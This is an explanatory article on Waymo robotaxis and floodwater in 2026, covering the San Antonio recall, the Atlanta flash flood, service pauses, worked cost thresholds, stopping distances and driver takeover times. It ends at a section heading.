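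That night, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo later told NHTSA that the car had detected potentially untraversable floodwater and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Retrieving the car took most of that Friday, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

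In a public statement that month, a Waymo spokesman described the car as "caught in the rising waters", which suggests that the water rose around it. In the account to NHTSA, however, the car detected the water and then drove on. Both descriptions could be accurate if the water was rising as the car went in.

About two weeks earlier, high water had trapped another empty Waymo at a San Antonio junction. Government Technology also reports that floods in Phoenix had stranded Waymos with passengers on board, including during a storm the previous September.

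On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. On 24 April its Safety Board, the internal body that rules on recalls, decided to recall all 3,791 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems that could run without a driver. Waymo said that 100% of them had the defect. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* adds that the company reviewed other flooded-road scenarios after the incident and found room for improvement, so the recall was probably based on more than one car's behaviour.

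Waymo described the defect narrowly, saying that on higher-speed roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect a potentially untraversable flooded lane. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA paraphrased this as software that may let a car "slow and then drive into standing water". The paraphrase omits the most informative part of Waymo's wording, which is that the failure comes after the car has detected the danger.

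### What may have gone wrong

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank on its recall form. In its reply, NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy but did not ask about the cause, so every explanation of the car's behaviour is an inference.

The limitation to higher-speed roads is one clue to why the car may drive in. Stopping on a fast road is more dangerous because other cars may hit the robotaxi from behind. Software that gave this danger too much weight would stop for a flood on a quiet street but only slow down for the same flood on a main road.

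Two other Waymo recalls make such a weighing error more plausible. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. It attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards, to failing to recognise the zone, or to both. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane. The software update that followed gave construction zones more priority over other hazards.

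The other recall concerns school buses. As Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars stopped or slowed for a bus with its stop arm out, then drove on before the bus had retracted the arm. The software included a feature to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until August 2025, when a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Cars then wrongly calculated that they were in the way and moved off. (NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the fix worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.)

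In the school bus case, and at least partly in the construction case, the software gave too much weight to a sensible reason to keep moving. The same may have happened in the flood case, but similar failures in the same company's software are only circumstantial evidence of that.

### Choosing between two errors

A car that approaches doubtful water can make two mistakes. It can stop for water it could have crossed, or it can enter water it cannot cross. Let p be the probability that the water is untraversable, C_stop the cost of a needless stop and C_enter the cost of entering deep water. The expected costs are:

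stopping: (1 − p) × C_stop

entering: p × C_enter

Stopping is the better choice when entering has the higher expected cost. Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_enter)

If entering deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 1/101, or about 1%. It should stop even if there is a 98% chance that the water is harmless. A planner that stops only when deep water is more likely than not would be correct only if the two mistakes were equally bad.

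The formula includes no penalty for a justified stop, although a car that stops for a real flood also blocks a lane. If every stop carries the penalty C_stop, the threshold becomes C_stop / C_enter. In the example, this raises the threshold from 0.99% to 1%, so the simplification makes little difference when entering deep water is much worse than stopping.

The threshold depends more on the road. Suppose a needless stop does ten times as much harm on a fast road as on a quiet street, because of the risk of a rear-end crash, and the harm from deep water is the same on both. The threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9%, on the fast road. At an estimate of 5%, the car would then stop on the quiet street but not on the fast road.

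### How often an alarm is right

An estimate as low as 5% may seem odd for a car whose detector has just signalled a flood. But floods are rare, and even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 wet patch in 1,000 is untraversable, and that the detector catches 95% of those but also raises an alarm at 2% of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 wet patches, the results would be:

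| | Untraversable | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (about 4.5%) are correct. With a threshold of 1%, the car should still stop at every alarm. It would make about 21 needless stops for each justified one, which is worthwhile if entering deep water is more than 21 times as harmful as a needless stop.

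The same alarm doesn't meet the fast road's threshold of 9%, so the car drives on. This would match the behaviour Waymo reported, without any fault in the detector. However, the figures behind the threshold are invented, and Waymo's software may contain no such formula. A learned planner could pick up a similar trade-off from recordings of human drivers, who slow down for most water but seldom stop.

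Better detection helps mainly by reducing false alarms. If the detector caught every untraversable patch but kept a 2% false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% instead would raise that share to 32%. The public detectors tested on FRED are far from that rate, since they marked water even on dry roads.

The weather matters at least as much as the detector. During a flash flood, perhaps 1 wet patch in 20 on low-lying roads is untraversable. An alarm from the original detector would then be right 71% of the time, well above either threshold. San Antonio had two flash flood warnings on 20 April, so software that assumed the odds of an ordinary wet day would have greatly underestimated the danger.

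Repeated alarms for the same patch also raise the probability that the detector is right. Two alarms would be right 69% of the time if they were independent, but the actual figure is lower because a reflection that triggers a false alarm in one camera frame will usually trigger another in the next.

### The cost of a needless stop

San Francisco had about 1,000 Waymo robotaxis in December 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If each passed ten wet patches in a storm, the illustrative detector would cause about 200 needless stops and nine or ten justified ones.

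During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). The woman who filmed it complained that the car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Elsewhere, a passenger spent an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over about ten times, and could no longer get through to the company's support line. Several robotaxis caused traffic jams, and Waymo suspended service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

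CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that by then Waymo had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route. The company may also have lowered the threshold for stopping, which would explain the stops in San Francisco, but no public document confirms this. Some of the stops may have been justified, since firefighters rescued two people whose cars were stuck in floodwater in another part of the city that same morning, and the water in the Mission District reportedly reached about three feet (0.9 m).

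The formula treats C_stop as fixed, but it rises with the number of cars that stop. Traffic can get round one stationary robotaxi, but a dozen on the same few streets can block those streets. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymos stopped at junctions with dead traffic lights, some in the middle of the junction, and other cars had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Axios warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could hold up emergency crews in a flood or an earthquake. A threshold that suits one car may be too low for a whole fleet in the same storm. Raising the threshold for every car would send more of them into deep water, so it makes more sense to have fewer robotaxis on the road.

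The drawbacks of stopping also depend on where the car stops. A car that turns into a side street before it reaches the flood doesn't get in anyone's way. Pulling over at the water's edge is less reliable, because many roads slope down from the middle to the kerb for drainage, which makes the water deeper at the kerb.

### Stopping distance

The car can choose to stop only while it still has room. During the delay t between detecting the water and starting to brake, a car with speed v travels v × t. It then slows at a constant rate a for v/a seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a). The total is:

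d = v × t + v² / (2a)

The speed limit on the San Antonio road was 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s. At that speed, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay travels 9 m before braking and 53 m while braking, about 62 m in all. The table adds two other speeds and harder braking that is still feasible on most wet roads.

| Speed | Distance at 3 m/s² | Distance at 5 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 26 m | 18 m |
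| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 62 m | 41 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 155 m | 99 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 65 mph needs almost six times as far to stop as one at 25 mph. From 62 m away, a camera picks up mostly sky reflected in the water, and a lidar like the one used for FRED gets few returns from the road. On a fast road, the car therefore has to decide whether to stop while it is still far from the water, when its evidence is weakest.

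Late detection is another possible explanation for the San Antonio incident. If a car at 40 mph detects the flood from 40 m away and brakes at 3 m/s² after a half-second delay, it reaches the water at 11.6 m/s, or 26 mph. This will happen more often on roads with higher speed limits. Waymo's wording counts slightly against this explanation, because "proceeded" is an odd word for a car that was braking but couldn't stop in time. Braking at 5 m/s² would also have nearly stopped the car by the water's edge.

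Harder braking passes some of the danger to the car behind. Suppose that its driver is also doing 40 mph, takes 1.5 s to react and can brake at 5 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of about 8.5 m is just enough to prevent a collision. If it brakes at 5 m/s², the gap has to be about 27 m, and many drivers follow more closely than that. After the robotaxi stops, approaching drivers have to notice it in time, perhaps at night and in heavy rain. These risks justify early, gentle braking and a higher penalty for stopping on a fast road, but not driving into a flood, where the car may end up stationary in the same lane anyway.

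The distance formula also gives the highest speed from which a car can stop within the range of its detector:

v = −a × t + √(a² × t² + 2 × a × d)

A car whose detector reliably recognises floodwater at 30 m can travel at up to 12 m/s (about 27 mph) and still stop before the water, assuming the same delay and gentle braking. In weather that could flood the road, the car should drive no faster than this even before it detects any water.

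### Slowing down to look

Slowing down was reasonable in itself, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors time to collect better data from closer up, where reflected sky makes up less of the light coming from the water.

The benefit can be large. Take the cost of a needless stop as 1 and the cost of entering deep water as 100, and suppose that an alarm has just put the probability of untraversable water at 4.5%. Driving in has an expected cost of about 4.5, and stopping at once costs about 0.95. Suppose instead that the car slows down, at a cost of 0.1, and takes a second look that is as accurate as the first and independent of it. If it stops only when the second look also raises an alarm, the expected cost is about 0.35:

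0.1 for slowing + 0.23 for floods missed + 0.02 for needless stops

A second look helps less if the car repeats the errors it made in the first. A closer view is also more useful for detecting water than for judging its depth, because mud hides the bottom at any distance.

Slowing down to look works only if the car has a fixed point before the water where it must stop unless the evidence shows that it can cross. At walking pace (1.5 m/s), a car needs about 1.1 m to stop, so that point can be close to the edge. Without a fixed stopping point, the software could keep putting off the decision, because each extra metre adds only a little risk. On a road that falls by 5%, creeping forward 2 m through the water takes the car 10 cm deeper. For the 2,100 kg car in the earlier example, that can more than halve the current it can withstand.

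The water's edge may also move. If the water rises 10 cm on the same slope, the edge advances 2 m up the road towards a waiting car. The car needs a clear way back, which is hard to find on a fast road with traffic queued behind it.

### Following other cars through

Other traffic can help an automated car judge whether a flooded road is passable when its sensors can't measure the water's depth. If a car ahead crosses with water halfway up its wheels, the water along that path is roughly half a wheel deep. Cars turning round ahead are good evidence that the road is impassable.

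But a successful crossing is weaker evidence that the water is harmless than it seems. Suppose that half of the cars that try to cross an untraversable flood get through, and that nearly all get through harmless water. After an alarm, each crossing then roughly halves the odds of an untraversable flood. One crossing reduces the probability from 4.5% to 2.3%, and three reduce it to 0.6%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the robotaxi would drive in.

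The calculation is valid only if the three crossings are independent, and they rarely are. All three vehicles may be heavy four-wheel drives, for which the Australian still-water limit is 0.2 m deeper than for small cars. They also crossed a little earlier, when the water may have been lower. The robotaxi also cannot count the drivers who turned back before it arrived.

Other robotaxis from the same fleet add even less evidence that a lane is open, because they run the same software. The seven Waymos that drove between the cones on 18 May were no stronger evidence than one would have been.

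### Do human drivers make the same mistake?

Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) presents the incident as an example of how driverless cars struggle with unexpected conditions "without a human driver's judgment". Human drivers also misjudge floods, and dozens die every year in the United States alone after driving into them. One could therefore object that Waymo recalled its whole fleet for a mistake that many drivers would have made on the same road.

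Nobody can test the objection properly without a count of the drivers who turn back. Waymo's better record on injury crashes, which Government Technology mentions, can't settle it either, because that record comes mostly from ordinary traffic. A car can have a low average crash rate and still behave badly in a rare situation. Koopman, who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, considers Waymo's statistical claims overstated. Koopman also expects the public to compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time, even if that is not the best way to minimise total harm.

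The Waymo's entry into floodwater in San Antonio looks harder to justify than the mistakes of many human drivers. Drivers caught in floods often misjudge the depth or the current, and many are trying to get home. The Waymo had nobody on board, and its software had already classed the water as potentially untraversable. An empty car adrift can still hit people or block a channel, and rescuers may go into the water because they cannot tell that it is empty. Software that counted only harm to its own passengers would ignore these dangers and take more risks when the car was empty. Waymos also got stuck with passengers inside during earlier floods in Phoenix.

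Waymo did not treat human error as a sufficient defence in its school bus recall. Its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses and decided to recall the cars anyway. The NHTSA filing doesn't include the rates or how much weight the board gave them.

Robotaxis with the same software and similar sensor readings will mostly make the same decision at a flooded underpass, whereas human drivers will make different decisions, and those at the back can learn from the ones who get stuck. A slightly wrong threshold can therefore put many robotaxis in the water in a single storm, even if each is only as likely as a typical driver to enter a given flood, but the company can also correct the threshold in every car at once.

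## Keeping cars away from floods with forecasts, maps and service pauses

A robotaxi operator can keep its cars away from roads that are likely to flood, rather than rely on each car to respond correctly when it reaches the water. It does this by narrowing the operational design domain until the danger passes. This works only if the operator identifies the right roads, or a large enough area around them, before its cars get there.

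### From a weather alert to a closed road

In outline, the process has five steps:

1. The operator gathers weather alerts, forecasts, rainfall measurements and observations from its own cars.
2. A rule converts them into restrictions. It might, for example, close every underpass on a fast road once half an inch (13 mm) of rain has fallen in an hour.
3. Software marks those roads as closed on the map that the cars use to plan routes.
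4. Cars already on a trip take another route or end the trip early. Empty cars park or return to a depot.
5. If the closures leave too few usable roads, or nobody can tell which roads are safe, the operator stops the service.

Closing a few underpasses is much less disruptive than stopping the service, but it can still severely limit the available routes. Underpasses are often the only way across a railway or motorway, so closing all of them may cut the service area in two.

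Stopping the service takes time because the cars are spread over a city. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion, as it explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a flood, the operator also has to make sure the cars park on high ground.

### Waymo's restrictions after San Antonio

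Waymo tightened the limits on when and where its cars can drive on 20 April 2026, the day floodwater carried off one of them in San Antonio. It excluded more of the conditions in which they were likelier to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this through weather-related controls and map changes, which it applied to all 3,791 cars that same day. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo calls this an interim remedy and says it is still developing the final one. It does not give rainfall thresholds or list the roads it closed to its cars.

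The restrictions changed where and when the cars drove. Nothing in the filing indicates that they changed how a car responds to water in front of it, so a car that met a flood on an open road after 20 April might still have slowed down and driven in. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* describes the remedy as a software patch that didn't work, which obscures this difference.

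In the United States, a safety recall requires the manufacturer to fix a defect, but does not by itself take any car off the road. AccuWeather (2026) confused the two when it wrote that Waymo was recalling 3,800 robotaxis "from roads in six major cities". An operator can change software or maps over a data link. Waymo owned every affected car and had already applied the interim remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May, so it had no owners to notify and no cars to call in. Waymo did pause service in some places, but it decided that separately from the recall.

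### The Atlanta flood of 20 May

The restrictions failed in Atlanta a month later. More than 2 inches (51 mm) of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The storm was small and almost stationary. Edwards (2026), who covers weather for Atlanta radio station WSB, reports that its core measured about 2 by 4 miles and sat directly over the city-centre motorways, while the airport had no rain.

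Clogged drains made the flooding worse. FOX 5 Atlanta's *This is why the Downtown Connector flooded during rush hour* (2026) explains that leaves and rubbish had collected in them during weeks of dry weather, so water pooled on the road. On the Downtown Connector, where two interstates share one road through the city centre, the water rose within two minutes and reached the windows of one car. Human drivers tried to cross it and got stuck.

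The order of events matters because Waymo blames the timing of the official alerts. The table combines the National Weather Service's *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) and its later *Flash Flood Statement* (2026) with local reports, including The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flash flood warning hits Atlanta after downpours during rush hour* (2026) and WSB-TV (2026).

| Time | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
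| About 3:30 pm | The storm settles over central Atlanta | Edwards |
| 5:00 pm | Traffic on the Connector comes to a complete halt | FOX 5 Atlanta |
| 5:16 pm | Forecasters issue a flash flood warning after 1 to 1.5 inches of rain | National Weather Service |
| Just before 5:30 pm | All lanes of the Connector shut | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| 5:48 pm | Rainfall reaches 2 to 3 inches, with flooding under way | National Weather Service |
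| About 6:00 pm | An empty Waymo is stuck on North Avenue | WSB-TV |
| 8:15 pm | Forecasters cancel the warning | FOX 5 Atlanta |

(FOX 5 Atlanta dates the formal warning to 5:52 pm, but the bulletin itself carries the earlier time.)

Waymo said publicly that an empty car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", but FOX 5 Atlanta reported that a Waymo was seen driving into a flooded street. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Have To Take A Break In Atlanta* (2026) cites a report by the television station 11Alive that the car drove into the flood and stalled, and a person drove it away about an hour later. WSB-TV reported that the water came almost to the top of the wheel wells.

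Both versions could be true. The car may have stopped because it stalled in deep water, or water may have risen around it after it stopped. But Waymo's wording leaves out whether the car was on dry road when it stopped, which is the most useful detail for assessing how it handles floods.

Waymo also told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*) that the car got stuck before the weather service had issued any warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's other internal triggers could take effect. If so, the car was in the water by 5:16 pm, about 45 minutes earlier than WSB-TV's time. Both accounts could be true if the car got stuck shortly before the warning and was still there at six, which fits local reports that it stayed for about an hour.

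Even on Waymo's timeline, the lack of an official alert is only a partial explanation. The storm had been over the city centre for more than an hour and a half, and at least an inch of rain had fallen. Waymo says that official alerts are just one of its inputs, so its own rainfall data should have given some notice. Either the threshold was too high or the rule acted too slowly. (San Antonio did have official warnings that day, so alerts had not been enough there either, at least if they came before the car reached the water.)

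### One passenger, three floods

Waymo said that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". One of those was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Her commute, which usually takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

Knudsen's car first got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, jerked to a halt, and pulled out by itself after five to ten minutes. Under a bridge near Mechanicsville, it then took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while other cars got through on the left. Remote staff helped it back out of the first and third floods. A human driver finally picked Knudsen up.

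This is one passenger's account, but it describes different failures from the one in San Antonio, where the car had detected the water. Knudsen, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), was surprised at how little the car slowed, and a car that enters water at normal speed has probably not recognised it as dangerous. The restrictions of 20 April were aimed at higher-speed roads, not at places like a church car park.

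Pulling over is the standard way to get a robotaxi out of trouble, but in this case pulling into the car park put the car in the water. A service pause that orders a fleet to park during a flood could repeat that mistake many times unless the map already marks which car parks and side streets stay dry.

### Pauses in Georgia, Texas and Tennessee

Waymo paused its Atlanta service on the evening of the flood, but in Texas it paused service based on the forecast alone. Click2Houston's *Waymo temporarily pauses driverless ride service in Houston* (2026) quotes a company statement from Thursday 21 May saying that Waymo had stopped service in Houston and Dallas "out of an abundance of caution". Waymo paused service in Austin the same day, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, and reports from a few days later also include Nashville.

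| City | Pause began | Service resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Antonio | Late April | September |
| Atlanta | 20 May | 27 May |
| Houston, Dallas, Austin | 21 May | Late May |
| Nashville | By 25 May | Late May |

News reports listed four, five or six cities where Waymo had paused service, depending on the date and on whether they included every pause. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis' weather challenges prompt service pause in four cities*, left out Austin. Transport Topics included it and counted five. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) appeared on 25 May, and Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* names Nashville as the sixth. Waymo also stopped using freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami that week because of construction zones, not flooding.

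The end dates of the pauses are less certain than the start dates. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) cites a Waymo statement that rides had resumed in every paused city. That cannot have included San Antonio, where service returned only in September. WSB-TV reported only that service had resumed in Atlanta and that each of the other cities would resume according to local conditions.

Atlanta's pause lasted a week, although the storm was over in an afternoon. Most of North Georgia was under a flood watch through Tuesday 26 May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), and the cars returned the next day. A flood watch means that flooding is possible, while a warning means that it is happening or about to happen. Pausing for the whole watch gives an operator days of notice instead of minutes, but it also keeps cars off the road for many dry hours.

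Waymo had already stopped its Bay Area service on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. By November 2026 it was also acting on forecasts there. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) describes a pause that the company and San Francisco's mayor announced ahead of Thanksgiving storms.

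### Too late for the street, too large for the underpass

Flash flood warnings give little notice because forecasters often issue them after radar shows that rain has fallen. The Atlanta bulletin described flooding as "ongoing or expected to begin shortly". When forecasters issued it, traffic on the Connector had already been stopped for about 15 minutes.

An operator can act on rainfall without waiting for a warning. If a street floods after R_flood inches of rain, and the operator's rule takes effect at R_trigger inches, the time left to clear the street at a rainfall rate r is:

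t = (R_flood − R_trigger) / r

The weather service expected 1 to 2 inches of rain in 30 minutes in Atlanta. At that rate, if a street floods at 1.25 inches and a rule takes effect at 0.5 inches (both hypothetical values), the street would flood 11 to 22 minutes after the rule takes effect. A car that has just begun a 20-minute trip might not finish it in time. If blocked drains make the same street flood at 0.75 inches, the gap shrinks to 4 to 8 minutes.

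The operator can gain time by lowering the trigger to 0.25 inches, but it would then close roads for ordinary showers on many days when nothing floods. A better estimate of R_flood would help more. R_flood depends on the slope of the street, the size of the drains and how much rubbish is in them, none of which is in a rainfall forecast. An operator could look up the slope and drain size in surveys and city records, but the amount of rubbish changes from week to week. Rubbish can build up in the drains during a long dry spell, which is reason enough to use a lower trigger for the rain that follows.

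A burst water main can flood a road without any rain, and no weather rule would cover that kind of flood. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to one, and the company did not answer.

Warnings also cover far more ground than the water does. The coordinates in the Atlanta bulletin enclose about 53 square miles (137 km²). By Edwards's measurements, the core of the storm covered about 8 square miles, or 15% of that. A flooded underpass might cover a few hundred square metres, less than a hundred-thousandth of the warned area. An operator that closes every road inside such a boundary loses service in most of central Atlanta to avoid a few low points.

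A rule that relies on a single rain gauge can instead leave flooded roads open. Weather stations are typically at airports, where conditions can differ greatly from those in nearby neighbourhoods, according to Future Transport-News' *Weather research to improve Waymo Driver system*. On 20 May, a rule based on the gauge at Atlanta's airport would have left every road open.

### Gauges, closure feeds and other cars

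More local data can narrow both gaps. A road flood gauge is a sensor at a low point that measures and transmits the depth of the water there. It detects flooding from blocked drains and burst mains as well as from rain, because it measures the water instead of predicting it. However, a city can fit gauges only at the places where it expects flooding.

The gauge also has to report often. If water rises as fast as it did on the Connector, a gauge that reports every five minutes could still show a dry road when the water is deep enough to float a car. An operator can partly make up for this by closing the road at the first few centimetres of water, or as soon as heavy rain begins nearby.

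Low-water crossings, where a road dips through a stream bed, tend to flood repeatedly. Operators can add a database of these crossings to the cars' map, with a rule that closes them all whenever heavy rain is forecast. This approach needs no sensor or exact timing, but it would help little in a place like central Atlanta, where the flooding depended on which drains had clogged.

Cities and states also publish road closures, which a fleet could read automatically, but these can lag behind the flooding. In the Atlanta flood, traffic on the Connector had been blocked for nearly half an hour when the lanes officially shut, so a car that relied on the closure could have reacted that late. The city's *Statement on Weather-related Traffic Conditions* (2026), which directed residents to the 511 traffic service, went up at 7:05 pm, almost two hours after the flash flood warning. Official closures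 can help keep cars out of a flood that lasts all evening, but they are less useful in its first minutes. They also concentrate on main roads, so they may never include a church car park or a side street.

The fleet may be the quickest source of local weather data. Each Waymo car acts as a mobile weather station and shares its measurements with the rest of the fleet in the city, according to Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025). The cars can detect drizzle that the local weather radar misses, according to Future Transport-News, and Waymo was already using such measurements in 2022 to help set its operational design domains. Most of this work concerns fog, rain and wet roads. Rain measurements from dozens of cars would show a storm only two miles wide much better than an airport gauge would, but they would not show whether the drains are working.

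Once one car detects a flood, the operator can close the road to all the others within seconds. This does not protect the first car, and reports go out of date quickly. If the fleet's cars pass an underpass at even intervals of ten minutes, the latest report is five minutes old on average, which is longer than the water on the Connector took to rise. The lack of a flood report is therefore weak evidence that an underpass is clear during a cloudburst.

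A flood report from a car is more valuable as a warning about the surrounding area than about the exact spot. If a car finds a flooded car park, other low ground nearby is probably flooding too, even where no car has been. Knudsen's robotaxi still drove into its second flood at normal speed, so if the first flood changed how the car or the fleet drove, it didn't change it enough. When one car gets stuck, a sensible rule would close every underpass within a mile or two and slow down all the cars in that area.

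Companies and cities could cover more roads by sharing flood reports. CBS News' *Atlanta among cities testing system that uses autonomous vehicles* describes a pilot in which self-driving technology spots potholes so that crews can repair them faster. Flood reports could be shared the same way, but they would need to arrive much sooner than pothole reports, since a pothole is still there a week later. Passing flood reports to a maintenance crew by the next morning would be far too slow.

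### Limits on rain

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down, had a California permit that did not allow it to carry passengers in anything heavier than light rain, according to *How Cruise vehicles return to the garage autonomously in heavy rain*. When the weather got worse, its cars drove themselves back to the garage. At that time, Waymo put a person in the driver's seat of every car whenever rain was forecast.

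Waymo has since become much more permissive. Its cars can drive in heavy rain, the Miami Herald reports, but it may pause them during "intense rain" or when flash flooding is possible. Meteorologists commonly class rain as heavy above 0.3 inches (7.6 mm) an hour, and forecasters expected the equivalent of 2 to 4 inches an hour in Atlanta. A light-rain limit would probably have ended passenger trips there well before the first warning, but it would also have ended them on many wet days without a flood.

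A regulator can easily check a numerical rain limit. But floods outlast the rain, and water can run downhill into a street where little rain has fallen. An operator that restarts its service when the rain stops may send cars to underpasses that are still flooded. A better rule would have operators use the rainfall limit to decide when to pause service, and require an inspection or a sensor reading at the low points before they restart it.

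### When a pause is worth it

Let q be the chance that a robotaxi trip ends in floodwater, C the harm if it does, and L the cost to a rider of losing the trip. A pause is worthwhile when:

q × C > L

If a car in floodwater is 5,000 times as bad as a lost ride, the operator should pause service when q, the share of trips that would end in the water, exceeds 1 in 5,000. Fleet size cancels out, so by this measure large and small fleets should pause at the same point, although a large fleet also causes more congestion when its cars get stuck. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate q for Atlanta, because the company said only that "a handful" of cars were delayed and did not say how many trips it was running.

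The calculation overstates the benefit of a pause because it assumes that the rider stays at home. Many will call a car with a human driver, as Knudsen did, and human drivers were getting stuck all over central Atlanta that evening. If the replacement trip has a chance h of ending in the water, the pause prevents only (q − h) × C of harm. A pause could increase harm if robotaxis handled floods better than the drivers who replaced them, but that seems unlikely for the cars as they were in May, given the evidence from Atlanta.

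Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in automated driving, told Transport Topics that pausing was the right short-term decision, but that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather because everyone else has to. In late May, more than half of the 11 US cities where Waymo had been running paid rides were without service for at least part of a week. People who had given up a car to rely on robotaxis would have lost their transport when walking or waiting for a bus was least pleasant.

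Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer in Georgia, thought Waymo had returned to Atlanta too soon. She wants regulators to make companies demonstrate safe driving in bad weather before they carry passengers, much as a new driver must pass a test. Companies will find that hard to do if their cars never drive in the rain. Smith expects that Waymo will need data from real floods, and that collecting it will probably take a lot of driving with a person at the wheel or supervising.

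## Takeover by a driver in the seat

A person in the driver's seat can still keep a car out of a flood that the forecasts missed and the software misjudged. With driver assistance (Level 2), the person must be paying attention, because the system may drive towards the water without warning. With a Level 3 system, the person relies on the transition demand (the system's prompt to take over), which may come too late or not at all.

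### The steps of a takeover

On a flooded road, a takeover from a Level 3 system would go roughly like this:

1. The person registers the alert, which may be a sound, a light or a vibration.
2. They look up from a book or screen to the road.
3. They put down whatever they are holding and move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
4. They work out what is wrong.
5. They choose a response, then brake or steer.
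6. They steady the car, which may be on a slippery surface or already in shallow water.

The steps overlap, and most people can look up and grab the wheel quickly. Step 4 is harder in a flood than in most emergencies. It's usually clear what to do about a stopped lorry, but a dark, shiny stretch of road at night could be a film of rain or half a metre of water. A driver who has just looked up also hasn't seen the rain getting heavier or the cars ahead turning round.

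With driver assistance, there may be no alert, so the takeover sequence starts when the driver recognises the danger. The driver may already have their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but this saves time only if they are thinking about what they see.

### How long people take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert to the first deliberate braking or steering. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster in urgent situations and if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, but few drivers will have practised a takeover for a flood.

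A car has to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They typically took about 4.5 seconds with nothing else to do and about 6 seconds while reading a magazine, but individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. Nobody had a reason to hurry, and drivers might respond in a similarly relaxed way to a flood alert that sounds like a routine request.

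In *Take Over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave people in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an accident blocking their lane. Those with 5 seconds acted sooner but generally handled the situation worse.

Drivers also need time to regain control of the car. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. At 60 mph, a car covers more than 900 m in 35 seconds. Unsteady steering may be harmless on a dry motorway, but it matters more on a wet road because standing water near the kerb can drag on the wheels on one side and a sharp correction can make the car skid.

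Drivers would probably respond less well to a flood than these figures suggest. People in a simulator know that something is likely to happen, and the hazard is usually a vehicle or a blocked lane. A driver who has used the same system for months without trouble has less reason to expect a problem, and floodwater is much harder to see.

### The rules for Level 3

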